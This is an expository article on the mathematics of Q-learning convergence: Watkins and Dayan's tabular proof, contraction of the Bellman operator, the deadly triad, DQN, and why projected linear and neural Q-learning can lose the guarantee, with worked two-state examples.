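# Convergence of Q-learning with neural networks and the deadly triad

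## What is Q-learning, and what would it mean for it to converge?

Q-learning is an algorithm in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Christopher Watkins introduced it in 1989. The algorithm estimates how much long-run reward will follow each action in each situation, and the agent can then pick the action with the highest estimate. In 1992 Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that these estimates converge to the correct values if a table stores a separate estimate for each action in each situation. Large problems need a neural network in place of the table, and the proof does not cover networks. With a network, the estimates grow without limit in some very simple examples, but the method works well in many applications. Researchers only partly know how much of the original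 guarantee still holds when a network replaces the table.

### States, rewards and the Q-function

The usual model of the task is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in a state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then returns a reward r and moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π gives each action a probability in each state. Because the process may never end, the sum of rewards could be infinite, so a reward that arrives k steps in the future is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If every reward has magnitude at most r_max, the discounted sum has magnitude at most r_max/(1 − γ).

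The Q-function of a policy, or its action value, is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q* is the Q-function for optimal behaviour. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, state in this form:

Q*(s,a) = E[ R + γ maxₐ′ Q*(S′,a′) | S = s, A = a ]

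In words, an action is worth its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. Replacing Q* on the right-hand side with any function Q defines a map from Q-functions to Q-functions, called the Bellman optimality operator T. Q* is its only fixed point. An agent that has Q* can act optimally without planning or a model of the environment by following the greedy policy, which takes the action with the largest value in each state.

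Sutton's tutorial slides, *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, illustrate this with a two-state example that uses γ = 0.9.

| State and action | Reward | Next state | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, action 1 | +10 | A | 130.39 |
| A, action 2 | −10 | B (80%) or A (20%) | 133.77 |
| B, action 1 | +40 | A (80%) or B (20%) | 166.23 |
| B, action 2 | +20 | A (80%) or B (20%) | 146.23 |

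A short-sighted agent in state A would take action 1 every time for its reward of 10. Action 2 gives a reward of −10 but usually leads to B, where a reward of 40 is available. Under the Bellman equation, action 1 is worth 10 + 0.9 × 133.77 = 130.39. Action 2 is worth −10 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 166.23 + 0.2 × 133.77), which is 133.77 up to rounding. Action 2 is therefore better, but only by 3.38.

### The update, with a table and with parameters

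Those figures require knowledge of the transition probabilities. Q-learning does without them. It starts from arbitrary estimates, and after each observed step from S to S′ it changes one entry of the table:

Q(S,A) ← Q(S,A) + α [ R + γ maxₐ′ Q(S′,a′) − Q(S,A) ]

The step size α is a small positive number. The target, R + γ maxₐ′ Q(S′,a′), is a single noisy sample of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with the current estimates used in place of Q*. The full expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error.

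Suppose all four entries start at 0 and α = 0.1. The agent takes action 1 in B, receives 40 and lands in A. The target is 40 + 0.9 × 0 = 40, so the entry for (B,1) rises to 4. Next the agent takes action 2 in A, receives −10 and lands in B. The target is now −10 + 0.9 × 4 = −6.4, so the entry for (A,2) falls to −0.64. The 4 in this target is itself an estimate, and a very poor one, since the true value is 166.23. Updating an estimate towards a target that contains current estimates is called bootstrapping.

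A table of four entries is no trouble. Backgammon, by contrast, has about 10²⁰ states. For problems of that size one writes the Q-function as Q(s,a;θ), a formula with a manageable number of adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The natural loss is the average squared temporal-difference error. In that loss θ occurs twice, once in the prediction Q(S,A;θ) and once inside the target. Q-learning differentiates the prediction and treats the target as a constant, which gives the semi-gradient update:

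θ ← θ + α [ R + γ maxₐ′ Q(S′,a′;θ) − Q(S,A;θ) ] ∇Q(S,A;θ)

The Q-learning update is not ordinary gradient descent, though it looks similar. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise a fixed objective, because their targets change with the estimates.

The table is a special case of this formula in which each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for every other, and Q(s,a;θ) is the sum of the features weighted by θ. In the example, θ then has four components. The gradient at (B,1) is 1 in the component for (B,1) and 0 elsewhere, so the semi-gradient update changes only that component, by α times the error, which is the tabular rule. When pairs share parameters, an update for one pair can change the estimates for others. If (A,2) and (B,1) shared one weight, the first step above would have raised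 both estimates to 4, although the agent had not yet tried anything in state A. This sharing lets a network generalise to states it has never visited, but an update for one pair can also make estimates for other pairs less accurate, including the estimate used in the next target.

### Off-policy learning and the deadly triad

Off-policy learning means learning about one policy from data distributed according to another. An agent that learns from someone else's logs does this. Q-learning does it even when the agent gathers all its own data, because the maximum in the target assumes that the agent will act greedily from the next state on. The agent cannot always act greedily, since it would then never discover that an action it had dismissed was better. A common compromise is the ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise.

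The mismatch affects both the states and the actions that appear in the data. In the two-state example, the optimal policy spends half its time in A and half in B. An agent that picks actions by coin toss spends two-thirds of its time in A, because action 1 keeps it there. With ε = 0.1 and correct greedy actions, the agent spends about 51% of its time in A, so the mismatch can be slight, but it persists as long as the agent explores.

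A grid world in Sutton's slides shows the practical effect. Each step gives a reward of -1, falling off a cliff gives -100, and two agents explore 10% of the time. Q-learning finds the shortest route, right along the edge, and keeps falling off because of its random moves. Its on-policy relative Sarsa, whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next, learns a longer but safer route and gets more reward during training.

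Q-learning with a neural network combines function approximation (the shared parameters), bootstrapping and off-policy learning. Richard Sutton identified this combination as a source of divergence in 1995, and John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy analysed it thoroughly in 1997. Sutton and Barto credit the name "deadly triad" to Sutton in 2015. They point out that estimates can diverge even when the policy is fixed or the environment is completely known, so neither optimising the policy nor sampling is necessary for divergence.

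Sutton and Barto write that instability can be avoided if any two of the ingredients are present without the third, but leaving one out does not guarantee stability. There are stability theorems for on-policy learning with a linear function of fixed features. For a nonlinear function, Sutton mentions an on-policy counterexample, which he calls contrived.

Of the three ingredients, function approximation is the hardest to give up, for the reason backgammon illustrates. Bootstrapping can be replaced with the Monte Carlo method, which waits for the complete sum of rewards and uses that as the target, but in many problems this method learns more slowly from the same data. On a 19-state random walk, Sutton and Barto found that methods that bootstrap after a few steps had lower early error than both one-step bootstrapping and full Monte Carlo. They concede that bootstrapping can hurt when the features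 describe the state badly, and give Tetris as a likely case.

Off-policy learning seems the easiest part of the triad to give up. For a single task, Sutton and Barto regard it as a convenience, since the on-policy method Sarsa can be used instead. They want it for agents that learn about many policies at once from one stream of experience. Deep learning practitioners have a more immediate reason to use it, because neural networks need a lot of data and an off-policy method can reuse each transition many times, long after the policy that produced it has changed.

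### The deep Q-network

The deep Q-network, or DQN, made the combination of Q-learning and neural networks famous. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published it in 2013 and, in a fuller version, in 2015. A convolutional network takes in a stack of four 84-by-84-pixel images from an Atari 2600 game and outputs a value for each possible action. The agent plays ε-greedily and stores every transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer. Training draws random batches from the buffer, which reuses data and breaks up the strong correlation between successive frames. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) observes that replay also makes the updates more off-policy, since the buffer holds transitions from a mixture of past policies. The 2015 version computes its targets with a target network, a delayed copy θ⁻ of the parameters θ, so the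 target becomes r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′;θ⁻). The program keeps this copy fixed while θ changes and periodically overwrites it with the current θ. With the same architecture and settings throughout, DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement-learning methods on 43 of 49 games and passed 75% of a professional tester's score on 29.

### Five meanings of "converge"

None of those scores shows that DQN's estimates converged, and the word itself covers several claims of very different strength.

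The weakest sense of convergence is that the parameters stay *bounded*, meaning they never grow without limit. Bounded estimates can still keep changing forever. For example, Sarsa with linear features is guaranteed not to diverge while it is also improving its policy, but it may "chatter" without settling. Bounded estimates can also be far too large to be correct. In the two-state example no reward exceeds 40, so no true value can exceed 40/(1 − 0.9) = 400, yet an estimate that hovers around 10,000 is still bounded. Van Hasselt and colleagues use the term "soft divergence" for estimates that go beyond the attainable range.

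*Convergence to some point* means that the parameters approach a fixed limit. This is a weak guarantee on its own, because shrinking the step size quickly enough can force it. If the table for the two-state example starts at zero and the step sizes are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, the estimates settle, but the step sizes add up to so little that the entry for (B,1) never reaches 5, let alone 166.23.

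A more informative claim is that the limit is a *stable equilibrium*. If the sampling noise is averaged out and the steps are very small, the parameters follow a differential equation called the mean dynamics, in which dθ/dt equals the expected value of the temporal-difference error times ∇Q(S,A;θ). This expectation is zero at an equilibrium. The equilibrium is stable if parameters that start close enough to it stay close and return to it. An algorithm that descends a stated objective may instead converge to a *local optimum*, a stationary point that is best among nearby parameters. Ordinary Q-learning with function approximation has no such objective in general, so "local optimum" is the wrong term for its equilibria. There may be several stable equilibria or local optima, and neither definition implies that any of them is close to Q*.

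*Convergence to Q** means that the largest error over all states and actions goes to zero, which the tabular theorem guarantees. With function approximation, this is impossible unless some setting of θ represents Q* exactly. For example, if (A,2) and (B,1) share a weight and have no other, they must get the same value, even though their Q* values are 133.77 and 166.23. The best compromise is 150, which is wrong by 16.23 for each.

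People who use Q-learning usually care most about the remaining sense, *a good greedy policy*, which depends only on how the estimates rank the actions within each state. If we add 1,000 to all four values in the example, every estimate is wrong by several times the true value, but the greedy policy is still optimal. The estimates could even diverge, growing together without limit, while the agent always chose optimal actions.

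Small errors in the estimates can make the greedy policy much worse. Suppose the estimate for (A,1) is 2 too high and the one for (A,2) is 2 too low, which gives 132.39 and 131.77. Each is off by only about 1.5%, but the greedy agent now takes action 1 in A and stays there, collecting 10 a step. Its return is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 instead of 133.77, a loss of a quarter. Taking action 1 once loses only 3.38, the gap between the two actions' correct values, but the agent repeats the mistake at every step, so the discounted total loss is ten times as large.

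By the same reasoning, if every estimate is within e of Q*, the greedy action is at most 2e worse than the best one at each step, so the total loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ). Here e = 2, so the bound is 40, and the actual loss is 33.77. The greedy policy is optimal if e is less than half the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state. In this example, half that gap is 1.69.

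## Why does Q-learning with a table reach the optimal values?

With a table, Q-learning converges to Q* with probability 1. This is because each application of the exact Bellman optimality operator T multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and the randomness in the sampled transitions averages out if the step sizes fall at a suitable rate.

### The Bellman operator shrinks the largest error

Take any two tables Q₁ and Q₂, and write ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ for the largest absolute difference between matching entries. This way of measuring distance is the largest-entry norm, or max norm. The fact to prove is

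‖TQ₁ − TQ₂‖ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

Start with a single next state s′, and let b be the best action there according to Q₁. The maximum of Q₂ in s′ is at least Q₂(s′,b), so

maxₐ Q₁(s′,a) − maxₐ Q₂(s′,a) ≤ Q₁(s′,b) − Q₂(s′,b) ≤ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

Swapping the two tables gives the same bound on the opposite difference. The maxima therefore differ by no more than the tables do, even if the tables disagree about which action is best. Regehr and Ayoub (2021) write out the rest of the proof line by line in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*. It starts by subtracting TQ₂ from TQ₁ at any pair (s,a). The rewards cancel, leaving γ times an average, over next states, of differences between maxima. Each difference has size at most ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖, so their average does too.

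A map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1 is a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, which for T is Q*. Setting Q₂ = Q* gives ‖TQ − Q*‖ ≤ γ‖Q − Q*‖, so after k applications of T the largest error is at most γᵏ times its initial value.

The two-state example from the previous section, with γ = 0.9, shows this. Each sweep below applies T to all four entries at once, with no sampling.

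| Sweeps | (A,1) | (A,2) | (B,1) | (B,2) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 166.23 |
| 1 | 10 | −10 | 40 | 20 | 143.77 |
| 2 | 19 | 20.60 | 54.40 | 34.40 | 113.17 |
| 3 | 28.54 | 32.88 | 64.62 | 44.62 | 101.85 |
| Q* | 130.39 | 133.77 | 166.23 | 146.23 | 0 |

The first sweep moves (A,2) from 0 to −10, further from its true value of 133.77. An individual error can grow, but the new error of 143.77 is still below the theorem's bound of 0.9 × 166.23 = 149.61. The greedy policy is optimal after two sweeps, although every entry is still wrong by more than 110. The contraction bound guarantees an optimal greedy policy only after 44 sweeps, when 166.23 × 0.9⁴⁴ is below 1.69, half the gap between the values of the two actions in A.

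Q-learning changes one entry at a time and moves it only part of the way to its target. Suppose for now that the target is exact and that the largest error in the table is E. After an update with step size α, the error of the chosen entry is at most

(1 − α)E + αγE = [1 − α(1 − γ)]E

which is 0.99E for α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The other entries stay where they were. No such update can raise the largest error, and once every entry has had a turn, in whatever order, the largest error is at most 0.99E.

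### Why the noise averages out

Q-learning uses a sampled target instead of the exact TQ. Suppose the Q-values are those reached after two sweeps, and the agent takes action 2 in A. If it lands in B, which has probability 80%, the target is −10 + 0.9 × 54.40 = 38.96. If it stays in A, which has probability 20%, the target is −10 + 0.9 × 20.60 = 8.54. The average target is 32.88, which is the value of TQ in the next row of the table. The noise is the sampled target minus TQ, so it is either +6.08 or −24.34, and its mean is zero.

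At every step, the next noise term has mean zero given everything that has happened so far. A sequence with this property is called a martingale difference sequence. Sampling therefore adds no systematic error to an application of T, though the target may still be wrong on average, since TQ may be far from Q*. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1994), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, trace this lack of bias to the form of the Bellman equation for Q, in which the maximum is inside the average over next states. In the equation for state values alone, the maximum is outside the average, and the maximum of several noisy samples tends to be too high.

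Noise with mean zero still has to average out, and this depends on the step sizes. Let αₙ be the step size at the n-th visit to a given pair. The theorem requires, for every pair,

Σ αₙ = ∞ and Σ αₙ² < ∞

The infinite sum of step sizes removes the influence of the initial estimate. After N visits, the initial estimate has weight (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_N) in the current one. This product is at most exp(−Σαₙ), which goes to zero as the sum grows without limit. Noise multiplied by αₙ has variance proportional to αₙ², so a finite sum of squares means that the total effect of the noise after visit N shrinks to zero as N grows. The choice αₙ = 1/n meets both conditions and makes each estimate the plain average of all its past targets. A constant step size of 0.1 violates the condition on the squares, and in a random environment the estimates then keep fluctuating around Q*.

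Since no step size exceeds 1, the sum can be infinite only if the agent visits every pair infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, acknowledge that this condition may seem strong, but argue that under their stochastic assumptions no method could guarantee an optimal policy with a weaker one. An ε-greedy agent with a fixed ε meets the condition if random actions can take it from any state to any other. The theorem does not otherwise restrict how the agent behaves, so off-policy data do not prevent convergence when the values are stored in a table.

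### The proofs of 1992 and 1994

Watkins and Dayan's proof, which Watkins outlined in a 1989 thesis, uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one transition and its step size α, and the cards are stacked in the order the agent collected them. A player in state s who chooses action a goes down through the pile to the next card for that pair. With probability α, the player accepts the card, collects its reward and moves to its next state. Otherwise, the player discards it and keeps looking. The player never returns to a higher card, and receives the initial estimate Q₀(s,a) on reaching the bottom.

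The best achievable value in this game, starting with n cards, equals the Q-learning estimate after n steps. If the top card matches (s,a), the player accepts it with probability α, which is worth the card's reward plus γ times the best value obtainable from the cards below. With probability 1 − α, the player continues as if the card did not exist. The expected value over these two outcomes is the Q-learning update. As the pile grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach the real ones, so its optimal values approach Q*.

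The argument is specific to Q-learning. In 1994 two papers connected the algorithm to stochastic approximation, the general theory of iterative methods that use noisy measurements, founded by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro in 1951. The existing theorems did not directly apply. Tsitsiklis (1994) explains in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* that the classical proofs track a smooth measure of error, such as Euclidean distance, but for discounted problems T is guaranteed to contract only in the largest-entry norm. Jaakkola and colleagues extended an older convergence theorem to that norm, while Tsitsiklis adapted the theory of parallel algorithms whose components update at different times.

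Tsitsiklis first proves that the estimates stay bounded. Suppose that from some time on every error is at most D. Each later error splits into a part produced by the noiseless targets and a running weighted average of the noise. The noise part goes to zero because of the step-size conditions. Every noiseless target is within γD of the true value, so the other part eventually stays below any bound greater than γD. With γ = 0.9, all the errors therefore eventually stay at or below 0.95D. The same argument then applies with 0.95D in place of D, and repeating it shows that the errors go to zero.

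Tsitsiklis's 1994 proof also covers more cases than Watkins and Dayan's. He points out that they implicitly treated the step sizes as fixed in advance, which rules out exploration that responds to experience. His proof allows the agent to choose its next action based on anything it has already seen, but not on future noise. It also allows unbounded rewards with finite variance. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) contains the first formally verified proof of the result for data from a Markov chain, written in the proof language Lean 4.

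### The mean dynamics of a table

For a table, the differential equation of the mean dynamics is

dQ(s,a)/dt = d(s,a) [ TQ(s,a) − Q(s,a) ]

where d(s,a) is the long-run share of updates that go to the pair (s,a). Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise*, describe how to use such an equation. One treats the algorithm as a noisy, step-by-step approximation to the smooth path, but one must first show that the estimates stay bounded, which is often the hard part.

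With a table and bounded rewards, it is easy to show that the entries stay bounded. In the example, no reward exceeds 40 in size and the discount factor is 0.9. If no entry exceeds 400 in size, no target can exceed 40 + 0.9 × 400 = 400. Each update replaces an entry with a weighted average of its old value and its target, so the new value cannot exceed 400 either.

The smooth path leads to Q* from any starting table. If the largest error in the table is E, the target for that entry is within γE of the true value, so the entry's error shrinks at a rate of at least d(s,a)(1 − γ)E, where d(s,a) is the pair's share of the updates. The largest error therefore falls at least as fast as exp(−d_min(1 − γ)t), where d_min is the smallest share of any pair.

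The share of updates each state-action pair gets affects how fast the table converges to Q*. In the example, the agent that picks actions by coin toss gives each of its rarest pairs one-sixth of the updates. An agent with ε = 0.1 and correct greedy actions gives its rarest pair about 2.4%. The guaranteed rate of convergence is almost seven times slower for the second agent, but both reach the same Q*.

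Tsitsiklis avoided the differential equation because it requires stable long-run shares, which an agent that keeps changing its exploration may not have.

### How fast the error falls

None of the 1990s proofs described so far gives a useful estimate of how long convergence takes. More recent work gives such estimates, usually under stricter assumptions about the data.

Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, analyse a constant step size with independent samples from a fixed distribution. The expected squared error, in the largest-entry norm, falls geometrically until it reaches a floor proportional to α. To bring the expected error down to e, their bound requires a number of samples of order

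1 / [ e² (1 − γ)⁵ d_min³ ]

up to logarithmic factors. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this by 100,000. The true requirement is smaller, since the bound comes from a general theorem and does not match the known statistical lower limit.

Shrinking the step size removes the error floor. With step size α/(k + h) at step k, where h is a constant, the expected squared error falls at a rate of 1/k if α is large enough, but convergence can be extremely slow if α is too small. Step sizes that shrink more slowly, such as those proportional to 1/(k + h)^0.8, give a rate slower than 1/k, but that rate does not depend on choosing α well.

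In practice, an agent's policy usually changes with its estimates, so the distribution of the data changes too. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove a convergence rate for this case in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$*. Their agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), which favours actions with higher current estimates. With step sizes proportional to 1/(t + t₀)^0.8, where t₀ is a large constant, their bound on the expected squared error (the L² in the title) shrinks at a rate of almost t^−0.6.

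In Liu, Xie and Zhang's proof, the shares d(s,a) depend on the table itself. The averaged update can then move two different tables further apart, so it is probably not a contraction. They show that it still brings every table closer to Q*, multiplying the distance by at most 1 − (1 − γ)d_min, where d_min is now the smallest share that any table could produce. This is enough for convergence. The theorem requires a policy that varies smoothly with the estimates, which rules out ε-greedy policies because they change abruptly whenever two actions swap ranks.

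*Switching Theory for Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) obtains a sharper rate for a constant step size, a fixed policy and independent samples. At any state, the difference between the maximum of Q and the maximum of Q* lies between the errors, Q − Q*, of two actions, the one with the highest Q* value and the one with the highest Q value. The difference therefore equals a weighted average of those two errors. This makes Q-learning a switching linear system, in which each step multiplies the vector of errors by a matrix that depends on the current weights in these averages, then adds noise.

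The worst long-run growth rate over all sequences of such matrices is their joint spectral radius. Lee proves that it equals the largest spectral radius for any single deterministic policy and never exceeds the contraction rate 1 − αd_min(1 − γ). For the coin-toss agent, the contraction rate is 1 − 0.0167α, while calculating the joint spectral radius from Lee's formula gives 1 − 0.0221α. The initial error therefore shrinks about a third faster than the contraction rate implies. Noise still leaves an expected error of order √α, and Lee does not claim a better overall bound for every problem.

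### What the proof uses

Watkins and Dayan stated their theorem for a look-up table only, and noted that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations. The proof relies on four properties, none of which a neural network is sure to have:

1. Each update changes one entry. Correcting one pair therefore cannot make the estimate for another pair worse.
2. The proof measures error in the largest-entry norm. T contracts in this norm whatever the transition probabilities are, and moving an entry part of the way towards an exact target never increases the largest error.
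3. The table can represent Q* exactly. It can also represent TQ for every table Q, so no update has to settle for an approximation to its target.
4. The weighting of the data does not move the fixed point. A pair with more data converges faster, but as long as every pair has a positive share, the only equilibrium is the table with TQ = Q.

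## Why does the tabular proof fail for a neural network?

The tabular proof fails because state-action pairs share the network's parameters. Q-learning can reach only the functions the network can represent, and fitting the targets with those functions can enlarge errors by more than the discount factor shrinks them. This can happen even with fixed features. A network is even harder to analyse because its features change during training.

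### Fixed features and the projected Bellman equation

Linear Q-learning represents Q as a weighted sum of fixed features, Q = Φθ, where the matrix Φ has one row for each state-action pair and one column for each feature. If there are fewer features than pairs, usually no choice of weights θ can represent TQ exactly.

The projection Π replaces TQ with the closest function in the class. Closeness here means the average squared difference, in which each pair counts in proportion to its share d(s,a) of the data. If D is the diagonal matrix of these shares, and no feature is a combination of the others, then

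Π = Φ(ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀD

and the projected Bellman equation is

Q = ΠTQ

*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) proves that the solutions of this equation are exactly the equilibria of linear Q-learning. The expected update is αΦᵀD(TQ − Q), which is zero when the Bellman error TQ − Q is orthogonal to every feature under the weighting D.

Q* solves the equation if some θ represents it exactly. Otherwise, the solution depends on the data. Suppose that (A,2) and (B,1) in the two-state example share a weight, while the other two pairs each have their own. The projection then replaces the targets for (A,2) and (B,1) with their average, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data.

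| Data | (A,1) | (A,2) and (B,1), shared | (B,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss agent | 117.65 | 119.61 | 129.41 |
| Equal shares for all four pairs | 160.94 | 167.72 | 171.65 |
| Q*, for comparison | 130.39 | 133.77 and 166.23 | 146.23 |

The coin-toss agent sees (A,2) twice as often as (B,1). At its equilibrium the targets for these pairs are 104.71 and 149.41, and their average, weighted by frequency, is 119.61. When the two pairs are seen equally often, their shared value rises to 167.72. This exceeds 150, the best compromise between the two Q* values, because the overestimate for (A,2) feeds into the targets for every pair. In both cases the greedy policy wrongly takes action 2 in B, and its true return from A is 40.26 instead of 133.77.

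Q-learning does converge in this example. Averaging several targets cannot produce an error larger than the largest error among them, so ΠT is still a contraction in the largest-entry norm. The estimates therefore approach its only fixed point, which is far from Q* and gives a poor policy.

### The Bellman operator and the projection need different norms

Most features do more than group pairs together, and projecting onto them can increase the largest error. Take two pairs with equal amounts of data and a single feature, equal to 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second. The class then contains only functions of the form (θ, 2θ), and the closest one to (1, 1) is (0.6, 1.2), so the projection raises the largest entry by 20%. With γ = 0.9, T is only guaranteed to lower the largest error by 10%, which may not offset that increase.

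The same projection lowers the data-weighted norm, √(Σ d(s,a) Q(s,a)²), from 1 to 0.95. No projection onto a linear class can increase this norm, because the projected function and the leftover error are at right angles and Pythagoras's theorem applies.

T does not always contract in the data-weighted norm. Suppose one state supplies 1% of the data, and every action in every other state leads to it. If two tables differ by 1 for all actions in that state and agree everywhere else, the distance between them is √0.01 = 0.1. After one application of T, they differ by 0.9 on the other 99% of the data, so their distance grows to about 0.9, nine times what it was.

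The composition ΠT therefore need not be a contraction in either norm. *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (2023) notes that the projected Bellman equation may then have no solution, and Lee and Lim add that a solution need not be unique. Meyn proved in 2024 that a solution exists under one specialised exploration policy. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) notes that this result left uniqueness and convergence open.

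Projections in norms that average the p-th power of the error, instead of its square, generally break the contraction too. *Contraction-Aligned Analysis of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization with Weighted Lp-Norm* (2026) examines these norms as a way to remove the mismatch, since they can be closer to the largest-entry norm.

Another way to get a contraction is to apply T several times before projecting. *Multi-Bellman operator* proves that ΠTⁿ is a contraction in the data-weighted norm if n is large enough. For example, if every state-action pair has at least 1% of the data, a vector's largest entry in absolute value is at most ten times its data-weighted norm. With γ = 0.9, 22 applications of T are then enough, since 10 × 0.9²² is about 0.98. Ordinary Q-learning applies T only once per update.

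Q-learning may still converge even if ΠT expands distances. In a two-state example by Lee and Lim, repeatedly replacing Q with ΠTQ diverges because each replacement multiplies θ by about −4. The expected linear Q-learning update with α = 0.1 takes a much smaller step in the same direction and reaches the solution exactly. Losing the contraction removes the guarantee of convergence, but showing that Q-learning diverges requires specific examples.

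### Why on-policy value estimation converges

The two norms can be reconciled for a simpler problem. *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) studies an agent that follows a fixed policy and estimates the value V(s) of each state under that policy. V is linear in fixed features, and the semi-gradient update has target R + γV(S′), which contains no maximum. The Bellman operator for the policy is T^π V = r + γPV, where r lists the expected rewards and P(s,s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′.

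The data come from the policy itself, so in the long run each state's share d(s) is its stationary probability, the fraction of time the agent spends there. The argument starts with one line:

Σₛ d(s) [Σₛ′ P(s,s′) V(s′)]² ≤ Σₛ d(s) Σₛ′ P(s,s′) V(s′)² = Σₛ′ d(s′) V(s′)²

The inequality holds for any d, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. The equality needs d to be the stationary distribution, which satisfies Σₛ d(s)P(s,s′) = d(s′). This means that transitions enter each state as often as it appears in the data. In the example with the 1% state, transitions enter that state about 99 times as often as it appears in the data, so the equality fails.

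The line shows that P cannot increase the data-weighted norm, so T^π multiplies distances in this norm by at most γ. The projection cannot increase these distances, so ΠT^π is a contraction with a unique fixed point, V_θ*. *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (2019) gives the same argument for the Q-function of a fixed policy.

It remains to show that small steps lead to the fixed point. The projected target is within γ‖V_θ − V_θ*‖ of V_θ*, while the current estimate is at the full distance ‖V_θ − V_θ*‖. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

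(θ − θ*)ᵀ ΦᵀD(T^π V_θ − V_θ) ≤ −(1 − γ) ‖V_θ − V_θ*‖²

The left-hand side is half the rate at which the squared distance from θ to θ* changes under the mean dynamics. It is negative everywhere except at θ*, so the smooth path always moves closer to θ*. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy then use a general theorem on stochastic approximation to show that the noisy updates converge to θ* with probability 1.

They also show that, in the data-weighted norm, the error at the limit is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error any function in the class could achieve. For γ = 0.9 this factor is 10. A sharper bound in a footnote, credited to V. Papavassiliou, reduces it to 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 2.3. The result guarantees convergence to a reasonably good approximation, but only for the value of a fixed policy.

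The convergence guarantee requires sampling states from the Markov chain's stationary distribution. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy report in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that, given a stationary distribution and any different sampling distribution, there is a Markov chain with that stationary distribution and a set of features for which the method diverges.

### Why the maximum breaks the argument

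Q-learning's target contains a maximum over actions, which invalidates the argument even if all the data come from the agent's current policy. As with a table, the difference between the maxima of two Q-functions is a weighted average of their differences over the actions. Lee and Lim treat these weights as a policy, which depends on both Q-functions and is generally not the policy that collected the data.

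For example, suppose an environment has one state and two actions. The current estimates for actions 1 and 2 are 10 and 9, and another Q-function gives them values of 10 and 13, so the two differ by 0 on action 1 and by 4 on action 2. Their maxima, 10 and 13, differ by 3, which is the average of 0 and 4 with weight 3/4 on action 2. An ε-greedy agent that uses the current estimates with ε = 0.1 takes action 2 only 5% of the time.

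In the data-weighted norm, the two Q-functions are √(0.05 × 4²) ≈ 0.89 apart. After applying T once with γ = 0.9, both entries differ by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the distance is 2.7, about three times as large. The data are on-policy and stationary, but the policy needed for the comparison takes action 2 fifteen times as often as the agent does.

Learning from the current policy also makes the shares d(s,a) depend on θ. The projection Π then changes as the estimates change, and so does the projected equation the agent is solving. With a table, the fixed point would stay at Q*, but with fewer features than state-action pairs it can move, as the two-state example showed.

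### Why the update is not gradient descent

Many convergence proofs in machine learning do not need a contraction. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes lowers its loss, and the parameters approach a stationary point under standard conditions. This argument also fails for Q-learning, because its expected update is generally not the gradient of any function.

There is a simple test. If a vector field is the gradient of a smooth function, its Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, must be symmetric, because the order of differentiation does not matter. For Q-learning with function approximation, the Jacobian of the expected semi-gradient is

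E[ δ ∇²Q − ∇Q ∇Qᵀ + γ ∇Q (∇Q′)ᵀ ]

where δ is the temporal-difference error, Q is the prediction at (S,A), and Q′ is the estimate for the best action in S′. *TDprop* (2020) derives the corresponding formula for state values. The matrices ∇²Q and ∇Q ∇Qᵀ are always symmetric. The term with γ comes from the bootstrapped target, and it is usually not symmetric.

This asymmetry appears even with a table. Consider the coin-toss agent in the two-state example, when action 2 has the higher estimate in A. The target for (A,1) then contains the estimate for (A,2), so the derivative of the update for (A,1) with respect to that estimate is 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3. The target for (A,2) does not contain the estimate for (A,1), so the opposite derivative is 0. Tabular Q-learning is therefore not gradient descent on any objective. It converges because T is a contraction, and when function approximation removes the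 contraction, there is no loss function that could be used to prove convergence instead.

*How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the symmetry test for updates that treat part of a loss as constant. It also notes that such updates can cycle forever without making progress.

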